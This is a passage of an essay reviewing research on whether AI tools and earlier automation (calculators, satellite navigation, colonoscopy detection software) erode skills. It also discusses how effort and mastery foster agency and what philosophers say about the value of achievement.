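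Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at supervised placement tests, using questions that the program had assigned at random. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 60 per cent of students would otherwise have got a question right, about 53 per cent now would. This estimate rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. The researchers also did not see anyone using a chatbot. But on unsupervised tests the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 per cent, and it is hard to think of a reason other than chatbot use why students would get better at word problems only when unsupervised.

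### Doctors who already had the skill

Pupils and new users of Trio were still learning. To find out whether people lose a skill they already have, researchers need to study experts who learned it before the machine arrived, such as doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor works.

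*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres. All had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done without the software.

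That is a large fall for such experienced people in so short a time, and lost skill may not fully explain it. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many examinations in the later period, including those done with the software. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences between the patients or an effect of the heavier workload.

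With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also puzzling because it is lower than their rate before they had any software. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Still, if the doctors had only become worse at spotting adenomas unaided, one would expect the software to make up for it.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated without it. That would be bad for patients, but it differs from forgetting what an adenoma looks like, because a doctor whose attention has slipped could presumably recover by looking more carefully.

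A later trial supports this more hopeful reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before software | With software | After software |
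|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was reliably better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade once doctors stop using it. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Inexperienced doctors also tend to improve with time, which could hide a small loss.

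*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. There is even less evidence about doctors who have never worked without the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with it later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six people. An improvement is at least plausible, because a trainee who is already searching the screen when the software marks a polyp she missed gets feedback on her own attempt, like the guitarist who tunes by ear before checking the tuner.

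### AI tutors that leave pupils the work

The most encouraging large trial of an AI tutor took place in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 pupils, to ordinary lessons or to lessons that used Google's Gemini for about half of class time (Google and Fab AI, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced a topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes were ahead by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from 50th to about 40th in a group of 100.

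Unlike the Turkish pupils who kept asking for the answer, these pupils were mainly looking for answers in only 5 per cent of conversations. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2 per cent of its messages and a guiding question in 76 per cent.

The alternative to AI also differed between the two countries. In Turkey, pupils without the chatbot worked through problems with a textbook after their teacher had explained the topic. In Sierra Leone, qualified teachers are scarce, so Gemini may have provided explanations that pupils would not otherwise have had. But the Sierra Leone trial compared whole lessons, so pair work and class discussion may explain some of the gain. The estimated gain is also imprecise, plausibly anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained much more than weaker pupils. The estimated gain was about 0.45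 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a pupil who started one below.

Pupils also have to use a tutor for it to help them. When a new tool or programme is optional, often only about five per cent of people take it up, according to Google and Fab AI. The teachers in Sierra Leone built Gemini into the lesson, and 69 per cent of their pupils used it for the full twelve hours the researchers had asked for.

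Liu and colleagues reported less favourable results in 2026, from a set of trials with 1,222 participants that Fan also describes. AI assistance improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of a group of a hundred down about sixteen places. The decline was mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints, but participants chose what to ask for, so other differences between them may explain this pattern.

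Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School adapted the exercises in an AI Python tutor, rather than its conversation, by giving students harder or easier problems according to how they were doing. These students did better on a final exam than students who had the same AI tutor but a fixed sequence of problems. Adjusting the problems this way is close to Bjork's advice that a difficulty should be one the learner can overcome.

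AI can also judge a learner's attempts. Fan describes a trial of 968 people in which participants practised responding with empathy while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. But learners don't always benefit from doing more of the work themselves. In another trial, with 329 students, those who received only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than those who also got specific advice. A beginner may not know how to answer a question such as "How could you improve this?"

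Differences between AI models do not obviously explain the mixed results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no reliable difference by model version, platform or length of use. A better explanation is that learners gain when they keep doing the thinking, but researchers have not tested this directly. Fan points out that they can randomly assign students to a chatbot that gives hints, but they cannot randomly assign students to think about those hints.

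Liang and colleagues' review of 56 studies, which Fan cites, gives this explanation some support. People learned most when the design left them with a lot of control. But only 21 per cent of the studies met minimum requirements for statistical power. Fan also warns that a learner can make all the decisions and still leave the thinking to the machine.

### Calculators

Teachers had a similar argument about pocket calculators in the 1970s, and researchers have had much longer to study them. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986). Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, and many improved. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

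Aimee Ellington reached a similar conclusion from 54 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels* (2003). Pupils' skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. Results were mixed when they took the tests without calculators, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered their learning.

These results look much better than those for unrestricted chatbots, probably because of which work the pupils handed over. A fifteen-year-old using a calculator for trigonometry offloads long division, which she learned years ago, but she still has to decide which lengths to divide. A nine-year-old using one may be offloading the arithmetic she is supposed to be learning. A chatbot can both decide what to divide and do the division, so an older pupil who uses one can fail to learn the material just as easily as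 the nine-year-old.

Schools also kept teaching arithmetic, so the studies show that pupils can use calculators without losing the skill if they practise it as well, but not what would happen to children who had only ever done arithmetic with a calculator.

### Satellite navigation

Drivers rarely practise finding their way once they have satellite navigation, because they can follow spoken directions without choosing a turning, looking out for landmarks or working out where they went wrong. *Wayfinding with a GPS-Based Mobile Navigation System* (2008), by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, compared people walking through a Japanese town who used a navigation device, used a paper map or had already been shown the route. The people with the device walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups. They also drew less accurate sketch maps afterwards than the people who had been shown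 the route.

Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot looked for longer-term effects in *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation* (2020). They tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way around a virtual environment. The heavier users did not rate their sense of direction as worse, which is some evidence against the explanation that people with a poor sense of direction use navigation more. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used navigation most in the meantime. Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers did not assign them to use navigation or do without it.

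A whole community can also stop passing on a skill. In *Satellite Culture* (2005), Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs described how this might happen among Inuit hunters around Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. The hunters traditionally found their way by the wind, the stars, named places and the direction of snowdrifts hardened by the prevailing wind. They learned this over many years of travelling with older hunters. Satellite receivers became common in the 1990s and were a great help in fog or on drifting ice, where landmarks are no use.

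An experienced hunter can use a GPS receiver and still notice when the straight route it gives him crosses thin ice. A young hunter who has always relied on one may not, and he is in serious trouble if the batteries fail in the cold. Older hunters worried that the young were not learning to travel without it. Snowmobiles and schooling had already changed how young people learned about the land, so the receivers were not the only cause. A young hunter needs somebody who still knows how to read the snow to teach him, whereas a driver who loses her sense of direction can practise again whenever she likes.

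In all these studies, researchers tested what people had learned by taking the tool away. Most concern schoolwork, programming, medicine or navigation, and most of the trials lasted between an hour and a few months. The results are good reason to expect that people who skip the effort will often fail to acquire the skill. The results do not show whether the skill was worth having, which depends partly on whether anyone will need it without the tool, as hunters in the Arctic sometimes do. Hardly anyone now learns to work out square roots by hand. A trial would no doubt find that today's pupils are worse at it than their great-grandparents were, but few people would consider that a reason to bring back the lessons.

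## How effort and mastery produce a sense of agency

People who defend practice can argue that the skill is only part of what a learner gains. A woman who spends a winter practising a Chopin nocturne can play it by spring, and she has also learned that she can do something she once thought beyond her. They would expect this to make her bolder about learning Portuguese or rewiring a lamp. If they are right, the practice did her good even if nobody needs another pianist, and she would not have got the same benefit from having a machine play the nocturne for her.

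### The claim, step by step

A pianist chooses a nocturne and practices it. As she gets better, she can tell that she has improved and that her practice is the reason. She concludes that effort pays off, which makes her more willing to try other difficult things. The argument that effort and mastery produce a sense of agency depends on each of these steps. A boy whose parents chose the violin for him may not care whether he improves, and a pianist who improves too slowly to notice may decide that she has no talent.

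Self-efficacy, the belief in her own ability that she takes away from the piano, would have to be what helps her with Portuguese, rather than the sense of agency she feels while playing. The psychologist Albert Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, proposed that people's expectations of their own efficacy determine whether they attempt something daunting, how hard they try and how long they keep going.

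Bandura thought people acquire these expectations mainly through mastery experiences, meaning their own successes, though watching others and receiving encouragement also help. People who have had only easy successes "come to expect quick results and are easily discouraged by failure", according to his account as reproduced in VirtualEduc's *Self-Efficacy (Part 1)*. But failure also undermines confidence, especially in someone who doesn't yet have much. So a beginner needs pieces she finds hard but can learn, which is close to Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties.

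### Choosing the goal

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory explains why it should matter who chooses the piece a musician plays. They argue that people have psychological needs for autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (doing things well) and relatedness (feeling connected to others), and that they keep at an activity without rewards or threats when it meets these needs. Paul Evans, Gary McPherson and Jane Davidson applied the theory to music in *The Role of Psychological Needs in Ceasing Music and Music Learning Activities* (2013). They questioned people who had taken up instruments at school ten years earlier. These people recalled their needs being better met when they were most involved in playing than when they gave up, though someone who has quit may remember the end as worse than it was.

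*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on AI-written goals. In it, 470 American adults described their past year. Some of them, chosen at random, then wrote three personal goals. The others copied out, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written based on their descriptions.

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | AI wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
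| Quality of the goals (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals were theirs (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Confidence of achieving them (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

"Quality" here means that a goal was specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. The AI's goals were much better by that standard, but people were less likely to act on them. The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with low self-efficacy than among those with high self-efficacy. Chi and colleagues think people with low self-efficacy are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

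The experiment relied on participants' own reports of what they did, and those who wrote their own goals may have chosen things they were already inclined to do. People in the AI group could not edit the goals they were given, so they were more like employees receiving targets than people discussing their plans with an assistant. The experiment is good evidence that a goal motivates people more when it is their own, but it does not show that they must set goals without help.

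### Seeing that the result is one's own

Bandura and Schunk (1981) argued that nearby goals build self-efficacy because they give people plenty of signs of progress, while distant goals give too few. They tested this with children who were weak at subtraction and had little interest in it. Some aimed to finish a few pages in each session, and others aimed to finish the whole set by the last one. The children with the nearer goals ended up better at subtraction, more confident and more interested. Similarly, a piano pupil would do better to aim to play one line by Friday than to compare herself with a concert recording, because that comparison will show little progress from week to week.

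People also seem to value a thing more when they can see their own work in it. In the first experiment in *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012), some students assembled a plain black storage box and others inspected an identical one that was already built. All of them then bid their own money for the box. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. In another experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for it. Other people bid 5 cents for the same frogs and cranes, and 27 cents for ones folded by experts.

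The effect depended on successfully finishing the task, and effort by itself added little. Students who built a small Lego model bid about twice as much for it as for their partner's. When students built a model and then took it apart, the difference was no longer statistically significant, even though anyone could have rebuilt the dozen-piece set in a minute or two. People who had to leave a box unfinished did not value it more highly either.

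In *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (2012), Mochon, Norton and Ariely examined why people value things more when they have built them. People who had built a Lego car bid $1.20 for it, while people who had only examined one bid $0.57. The builders were also in a better mood, but feelings of competence explained their higher bids and mood did not. The researchers measured those feelings by asking how proud people were of the car and whether they planned to show it off.

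Another experiment by Mochon and colleagues gives less support to the case for practice. People who wrote about their most important value before assembling a box did not bid extra for their own work. If a short essay about family or honesty can satisfy the same need as building something, practice is only one of several ways to feel capable. Someone with a happy family and a good opinion of herself might get less from practicing the nocturne than an anxious person would.

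### Coffee by hand

Coffee is a good test of everyday automation because people make it every day and can buy a machine that does nearly all the work. *Designing everyday automation with well-being in mind* (Klapperich, Uhde and Hassenzahl, 2020) describes a laboratory study in which 20 people made coffee both with a pod machine and by hand, grinding the beans and using a stovetop pot. Making it by hand took more than eleven minutes instead of three. People enjoyed it more and felt more competent, but they also had more bad moments, mostly because turning the grinder was tiring or something went wrong.

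Klapperich and colleagues then gave a hand grinder and a French press to ten households that owned coffee machines. In the second week, people could use either the machine or the hand tools, and they made 106 of their 199 coffees by hand. On a scale from −4 to +4, the balance of good over bad feelings averaged 2.10 for coffee made by hand and 1.11 for machine coffee. Feelings of competence averaged 3.54 and 2.68 respectively on a five-point scale. The difference in competence was statistically significant within that week, but not when the researchers compared coffee made by hand with the previous week's machine coffee.

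The equipment was new, and people presumably used it when they had time to spare, so novelty and leisure may explain part of the difference. Six of the 25 people used only the machine that week, and three made no coffee at all. Complaints about making coffee by hand were mainly about the extra work and the wait. Many people evidently like to do part of a chore themselves, although a good number would rather get the coffee without the work.

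### Learning that effort works

Noticing progress is supposed to teach a learner that her actions make a difference. The best-known research on this began in 1967, when Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end the shock for both by pressing a panel, and nothing the other dog did had any effect. Later they put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to jump, but most of the others did not. Seligman and Maier inferred that these dogs had learned that trying was useless, a phenomenon that became known as learned helplessness.

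In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation. They now think that prolonged shock makes an animal passive without any learning, and that the animal has to learn that it has control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier set out the evidence, mostly from rats, in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023). When a rat learns that turning a wheel stops a shock, part of its prefrontal cortex becomes active and quietens the brainstem cells that produce the passivity. The protection can last and carry over to new situations. Male rats that had controlled a shock in adolescence still coped better with inescapable shocks 56 days later. In another experiment, rats that had controlled a shock competed harder a week later for a warm spot on a cold floor.

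The revision helps the case for practice because it implies that people may need experience of control, and not just an absence of bad experiences, to become persistent. Baratta and colleagues speculate that someone who has had only pleasant experiences could not acquire this protection. However, female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did but normally gained no protection from it. The researchers found that the females relied on brain circuits for habits, while the males used circuits that track what an action achieves.

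There is some similar evidence from people. *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* reports that participants who had been through unpleasant events they could not control did less to avoid a new one, but began trying again in another setting where their actions worked. This is an encouraging sign that passivity can lift quickly, though participants may just have noticed that avoidance worked in the new setting. Avoiding unpleasant events is also very different from learning a skill such as playing the piano.

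### After the machine has helped

If people learn from experience that effort works, they might learn the opposite by watching a machine do the work in seconds. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the trials that Fan describes, which also found a decline in unaided performance. Participants solved problems with or without an AI assistant and were then given three more to do without it. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so skipping is a fair measure of their willingness to try.

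| Experiment | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without having had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with better controls | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 8% | 1% |

The difference in the repeated fractions experiment was not statistically significant. In that experiment, people who had mostly asked the AI for answers skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slow to people who have just had instant answers, and that these people never find out what they could have managed alone. The second suggestion is close to Bandura's theory, but the researchers tested neither. They also gave the final problems immediately after taking the AI away, and the effect might be gone by the next morning.

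Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in enthusiasm in four experiments with 3,500 people, who did writing tasks such as drafting an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone. Their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, according to *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025). Wu and colleagues attribute this to people not feeling fully in charge of the work they had done with ChatGPT.

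However, Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) reports that people who returned to working alone after using generative AI felt more in control but also more bored. This suggests that control is not enough to make effort rewarding, and that the goal may matter too. Few people particularly want to write a performance review, and doing it by hand is duller after seeing a chatbot do it.

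Just believing that an AI has done the work may discourage a few people from trying it themselves. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment by Nikolova and colleagues with 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Everybody read the same three slogans encouraging people to drink water, but half were told that AI software had written them and half that a marketing professional had. About a quarter of all participants then volunteered a slogan of their own, and the share was 3.4 percentage points lower in the AI group. That group also found the task less meaningful, though the difference was very small (0.07 standard deviations).

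Education research is often more favourable to AI. *Generative AI an academic equalizer* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation, perhaps because quick help made success seem possible. This need not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, who included only people who could already do simple problems. A beginner who is about to give up has more to gain from help, and according to Bandura's theory, an early success might greatly increase her confidence.

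### Whether persistence carries over

The belief that effort works is of limited use if it applies only to the skill that taught it. Noba's *Self-Efficacy* stresses that self-efficacy is not a global trait, so a pianist can be confident at the keyboard and feel hopeless about tax forms. Music lessons also fail to raise general intelligence, which is another reason for caution about assuming that the belief carries over, although willingness to work may transfer more readily than working memory.

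Robert Eisenberger argued in *Learned Industriousness* (1992) that if effort repeatedly leads to reward, people come to associate the feeling of effort with the reward and find it less unpleasant, whatever they are working at. In one of his experiments, students who had first worked on hard problems were less likely to cheat on a later set of anagrams than students who had worked on easy ones. In *Rewarding Cognitive Effort Increases the Intrinsic Value of Mental Labor* (2022), Georgia Clay and colleagues paid some people according to how hard they worked at a memory task. Those people later chose harder arithmetic problems, although they knew they would no longer earn anything for them. Both experiments tested people soon afterwards on rather similar puzzles, so the carry-over they show is modest.

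For *Ever Failed, Try Again, Succeed Better* (2019), Sule Alan, Teodora Boneva and Seda Ertac randomly chose primary schools in Istanbul to teach nine- and ten-year-olds that ability grows with effort and that failure is a normal part of learning. Teachers used videos, stories and classroom activities. The researchers then let the children choose between an easy number game with a small prize and a hard one with a larger prize. Children who had taken the lessons were more likely to choose the hard game and to return to it after failing. Two and a half years later, they scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics than children who had not taken the lessons.

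This is the best evidence that a belief in effort can change what people attempt, and the change lasted. But the teachers taught the belief directly, whereas a child learning the violin has to reach it on her own and may conclude instead that she is musical, or that she isn't. *Can Grit Be Taught?*, by Indhira Santos and colleagues, reports mixed results from a much larger trial of similar lessons in North Macedonia. Pupils described themselves as more persevering afterwards but less consistent in their interests, and grades improved only among disadvantaged pupils.

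Eugenia Costa-Giomi came closer to testing the effect of the piano itself in *Effects of Three Years of Piano Instruction* (2004). Sixty-three children from lower-income families in Montreal had three years of lessons, and 54 similar children had none. The pianists gained in self-esteem but not in mathematics or language. The comparison group received nothing in place of the lessons, so a teacher's regular attention might have had the same effect. Self-esteem also differs from readiness to try something hard. A proper test would offer both groups a difficult, unrelated task and see who persisted.

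Accomplished musicians are often very persistent, but they may have become accomplished because they were already persistent. In the 2017 meta-analysis *Much Ado About Grit*, Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms raised related doubts about grit, the psychologist Angela Duckworth's term for perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Across 88 samples with nearly 67,000 people, grit scores correlated at 0.84 with scores for conscientiousness, a personality trait that psychologists have measured for decades, and were only modestly related to performance. Conscientiousness can change, but it is fairly stable in adults, and a few years of practicing an instrument may not shift it much.

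### Why people value effort they dislike

People usually prefer to avoid effort, although the argument so far treats it as something they come to appreciate. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies with 4,670 participants and found that the more mental effort a task took, the more frustrated and irritated people felt. This was true across many kinds of task and in every population examined, though the link was weaker in Asian countries than in Europe or North America. Shulman's remark about music is therefore roughly what a psychologist would predict. Many children who start an instrument give it up, and those who quit early experience the frustration without gaining mastery.

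Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola call this conflict the effort paradox in *The Effort Paradox* (2018). People will usually take the easier of two routes to the same reward, yet they also value things more when they have worked for them, and they sometimes choose an activity because it is hard. Timing explains part of the conflict. The pianist spends an irritating hour practicing on Tuesday and enjoys the result for months. David and colleagues measured what people felt about a demanding task, whereas Norton and colleagues asked what people thought of a finished product. Timing doesn't explain why anyone looks forward to the irritating hour, but Eisenberger's theory might. If the pianist's hard work has often been rewarded, the strain itself begins to seem promising.

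A less flattering explanation is that people are justifying the effort they have already made. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. The discussion was dull, but women who had endured the severe initiation liked it more than the others did. People don't like to admit that they suffered for nothing. A pianist who has given up two thousand evenings to learn a nocturne may be similarly unwilling to think the time was wasted.

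Self-justification probably explains part of why people value what they build, but it fits the Lego experiment badly. Students who built a model and took it apart had worked for nothing and so had the most to justify, yet they did not value their models reliably more than students who had built nothing. Norton and colleagues also cite experiments in which rats and starlings preferred food they had to work for, and these animals seem unlikely to have been protecting their self-image.

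People can still be wrong about what their effort has produced. Students who folded origami cranes expected others to bid about 21 cents for them, roughly four times what outsiders had offered for amateur work. The students were overestimating what others would pay. A woman who loves her own clumsy performance of the nocturne doesn't make this mistake unless she expects strangers to pay for it.

### Directing a machine

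People who tell an AI what to make also choose a goal and see a result, so they might get a sense of agency without years of practice. The coffee researchers tested this idea by attaching a crank to an electric grinder. The motor did the grinding, but its speed depended on how fast the user turned the crank. In the laboratory, 15 people enjoyed it more than an ordinary electric grinder and wanted to keep going for longer. In *Understanding and Designing Automation with Peoples' Wellbeing in Mind*, Klapperich, Uhde and Hassenzahl (2019) quote a user in a later home study who complained of the ordinary grinder, "I'm not needed for it". The crank was technically unnecessary too, but it gave people control over something they could see and hear. However, when eight people had each grinder at home for a week, they ground coffee less often with the crank, and it did not reliably improve their mood.

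In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked 31 people to produce very short stories, some by themselves and some by writing instructions for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their feeling that a story was their own averaged 1.80 out of 7 with three-word instructions, 3.90 with instructions of 50 to 100 words, and 4.57 when the instructions were as long as the story. For stories they wrote themselves, it averaged 6.29.

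People found writing the longest instructions about as mentally demanding as writing the story, so laziness doesn't easily explain the remaining gap. Some said that longer instructions let them shape the story and made it feel more like theirs, but GPT-3.5 had still written the final text. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) distinguishes ownership from agency, because a person can feel in control of a process without feeling that the product is hers. It suggests that agency may depend on whether users see their input change the result. In one earlier study it cites, people felt more ownership of a text when they had more influence over it, but personalising the text for them made no difference.

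Research on work shows the same pattern. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found their jobs more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that people can be less satisfied and do worse work when they have only a passive part in the early creative stages. This may harm skilled writers most.

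Directing an AI can therefore provide some sense of agency, and a person who gets better at it can have mastery experiences. A film director makes hundreds of decisions that audiences can see on the screen, even though someone else operates the camera. A user who types three words makes hardly any such decisions. Better models may widen this gap. If a careless request produces as good a song as a careful one, the user has less reason to take care and fewer signs that her care affected the result.

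## Why achievement may matter in itself, and what automation does to it

A pianist may master a nocturne without becoming more confident about learning a language or better at reasoning, and she may be too tired to enjoy the result. Many people would still say that she had done something worthwhile. Psychologists can measure her skill, confidence and pleasure, but no experiment can show whether the achievement is good in itself. Philosophers approach that question by proposing a reason why achievements are good and checking whether its implications for particular cases are plausible.

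Les Stewart, an Australian, spent sixteen years typing every number from one to a million in words, and finished in 1998. The task was hard and had no practical use. A woman who phones for an ambulance when her neighbour collapses does something easy that may save his life. A good theory of achievement should explain what, if anything, was worthwhile about Stewart's typing, without implying that he did something better than she did.

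### Bradford on difficulty and the will

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory in her book *Achievement*, which defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes its product. The product need not be valuable. Paula Radcliffe's record-breaking marathon was a great achievement, although crossing a finish line has no value in itself. The process must be difficult for the person doing it, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. Similarly, a climber who reaches the top of Everest achieves something that a helicopter passenger does not.

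Bradford requires competence, which means roughly knowing what one is doing. This excludes people who struggle towards a goal with a hopelessly confused idea of how to reach it. She doesn't require success to be likely. She counts a runner's win against a large field of equally good rivals as an achievement, and also the development of penicillin, which involved a good deal of luck.

People usually avoid difficulty, so Bradford has to explain how it can make anything good. She relies on perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle, which holds that it is good for people to develop and use the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Perfectionists usually cite reason as one such capacity, and Bradford adds the will, which people use heavily whenever they do something difficult. Competence also exercises reason, so an achievement draws on both. A valuable product makes the achievement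 better, but *The Value of Achievements* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the product cannot account for all of the achievement's value.

Stewart kept up his effort for sixteen years and knew what he was doing, so Bradford has to credit him with an achievement. The phone call is too easy to count as an achievement. Bradford regards achievement as only one value among many, so she can still say that the woman did the more important thing.

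Bradford considers a similar objection, that washing all one's clothes on a washboard is difficult but hardly seems worth taking up. She replies that people do bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and that what they choose to do in their leisure shows what they find worth doing for its own sake. She adds that most people have more valuable achievements to pursue than laundry. This second reply would be weaker in a post-work world, where people would have more time for both. Bradford would then need to explain why a year at the piano is better than an equally strenuous year at the washboard. She would probably have to argue that the piano makes more use of reason, since both take plenty of will.

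Sukaina Hirji argues in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) that Bradford focuses too narrowly on the will. She thinks an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities, including creativity. Her account better explains the achievement of a poet who writes superb poems in effortless bursts. Bradford could reply that most poets would find the same poems difficult, but other people's difficulty doesn't explain why this poet's work is valuable if the value comes from using one's will. Hirji also has grounds for rating Stewart's typing below a good poem, because the typing took enormous persistence but very little invention.

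### Hurka on goals within goals

In *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka offers another explanation of why difficulty is good. He starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could make people feel they were climbing Everest or curing cancer while they lay connected to it. Many people think a life on the machine would lack something, and Hurka suggests that it lacks a rational connection to reality. People have this connection through knowledge when they have good grounds for beliefs that match the world, and through achievement when they make the world match their goals and had good grounds for expecting to succeed.

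Hurka thinks an achievement is better when it brings many smaller goals together. He illustrates this with a deliberately artificial calculation, in which each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it:

V = Σ (1 + nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of goals that served goal i. Suppose a pianist wants to perform a nocturne. She needs a secure left hand, which depends on accurate leaps and clean pedalling, and an expressive right hand, which depends on good fingering and control of tone. The four smallest goals are worth one unit each, the two goals for her hands are worth three each, and the performance is worth seven. The total is 17, while seven unrelated successes would be worth only seven. The structure that adds this value also makes the performance more difficult, because she can fail at more points.

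The same arithmetic gives Stewart an absurdly high score of 2,000,001 if each number he typed was a means to finishing the set. Hurka avoids this result by suggesting that achievements whose smaller goals are all of the same repetitive type may have no significant value. That seems sensible, but it makes variety and organisation matter more than difficulty as such. Hurka is also unsure about purely physical difficulty, and wonders why people admire a weightlifter's brute strength but don't admire the winner of a pie-eating contest.

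On Hurka's account, phoning for an ambulance for a neighbour has little value as an achievement because it takes only a few simple steps. The call matters because the neighbour's life is at stake. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, Hurka proposed in lectures on knowledge and achievement that the significance of a goal depends only on its generality. If so, reaching a goal is not a greater achievement merely because other people find the result useful.

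### Rawls and MacIntyre

John Rawls made a more modest claim in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). By his Aristotelian principle, other things being equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and their enjoyment increases as those abilities become more developed or complex. Someone who plays both chess and draughts well, for example, will generally prefer chess. Rawls added that people who watch others perform skilfully often want to learn to do the same.

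The principle describes what people enjoy, so it does not imply that a complex activity is better in itself. Rawls allowed for exceptions, such as a man who is clever enough to earn his living by solving hard mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass on well-kept lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for this man, and he could accept the same about Stewart and his typewriter. The woman who phones for an ambulance has an excellent reason to call that is unrelated to enjoying her abilities. Automation barely affects Rawls's point, because chess remains more complex than draughts however well machines play both. But the principle is more help to someone who already plays well than to a beginner, who has few developed abilities to enjoy.

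Alasdair MacIntyre explained in *After Virtue* (1981) how a beginner might come to value an activity for itself. He imagined offering a child sweets to play chess, and more sweets if she wins. While she wants only the sweets, she has every reason to cheat. In time she may come to care about strategic imagination and the particular kind of analysis that chess requires, and then she would defeat only herself by cheating. MacIntyre called these goods internal to chess because people can get them only by playing chess or something very like it, and can recognise them only through that experience. Money and fame are external goods, which people can get in many other ways.

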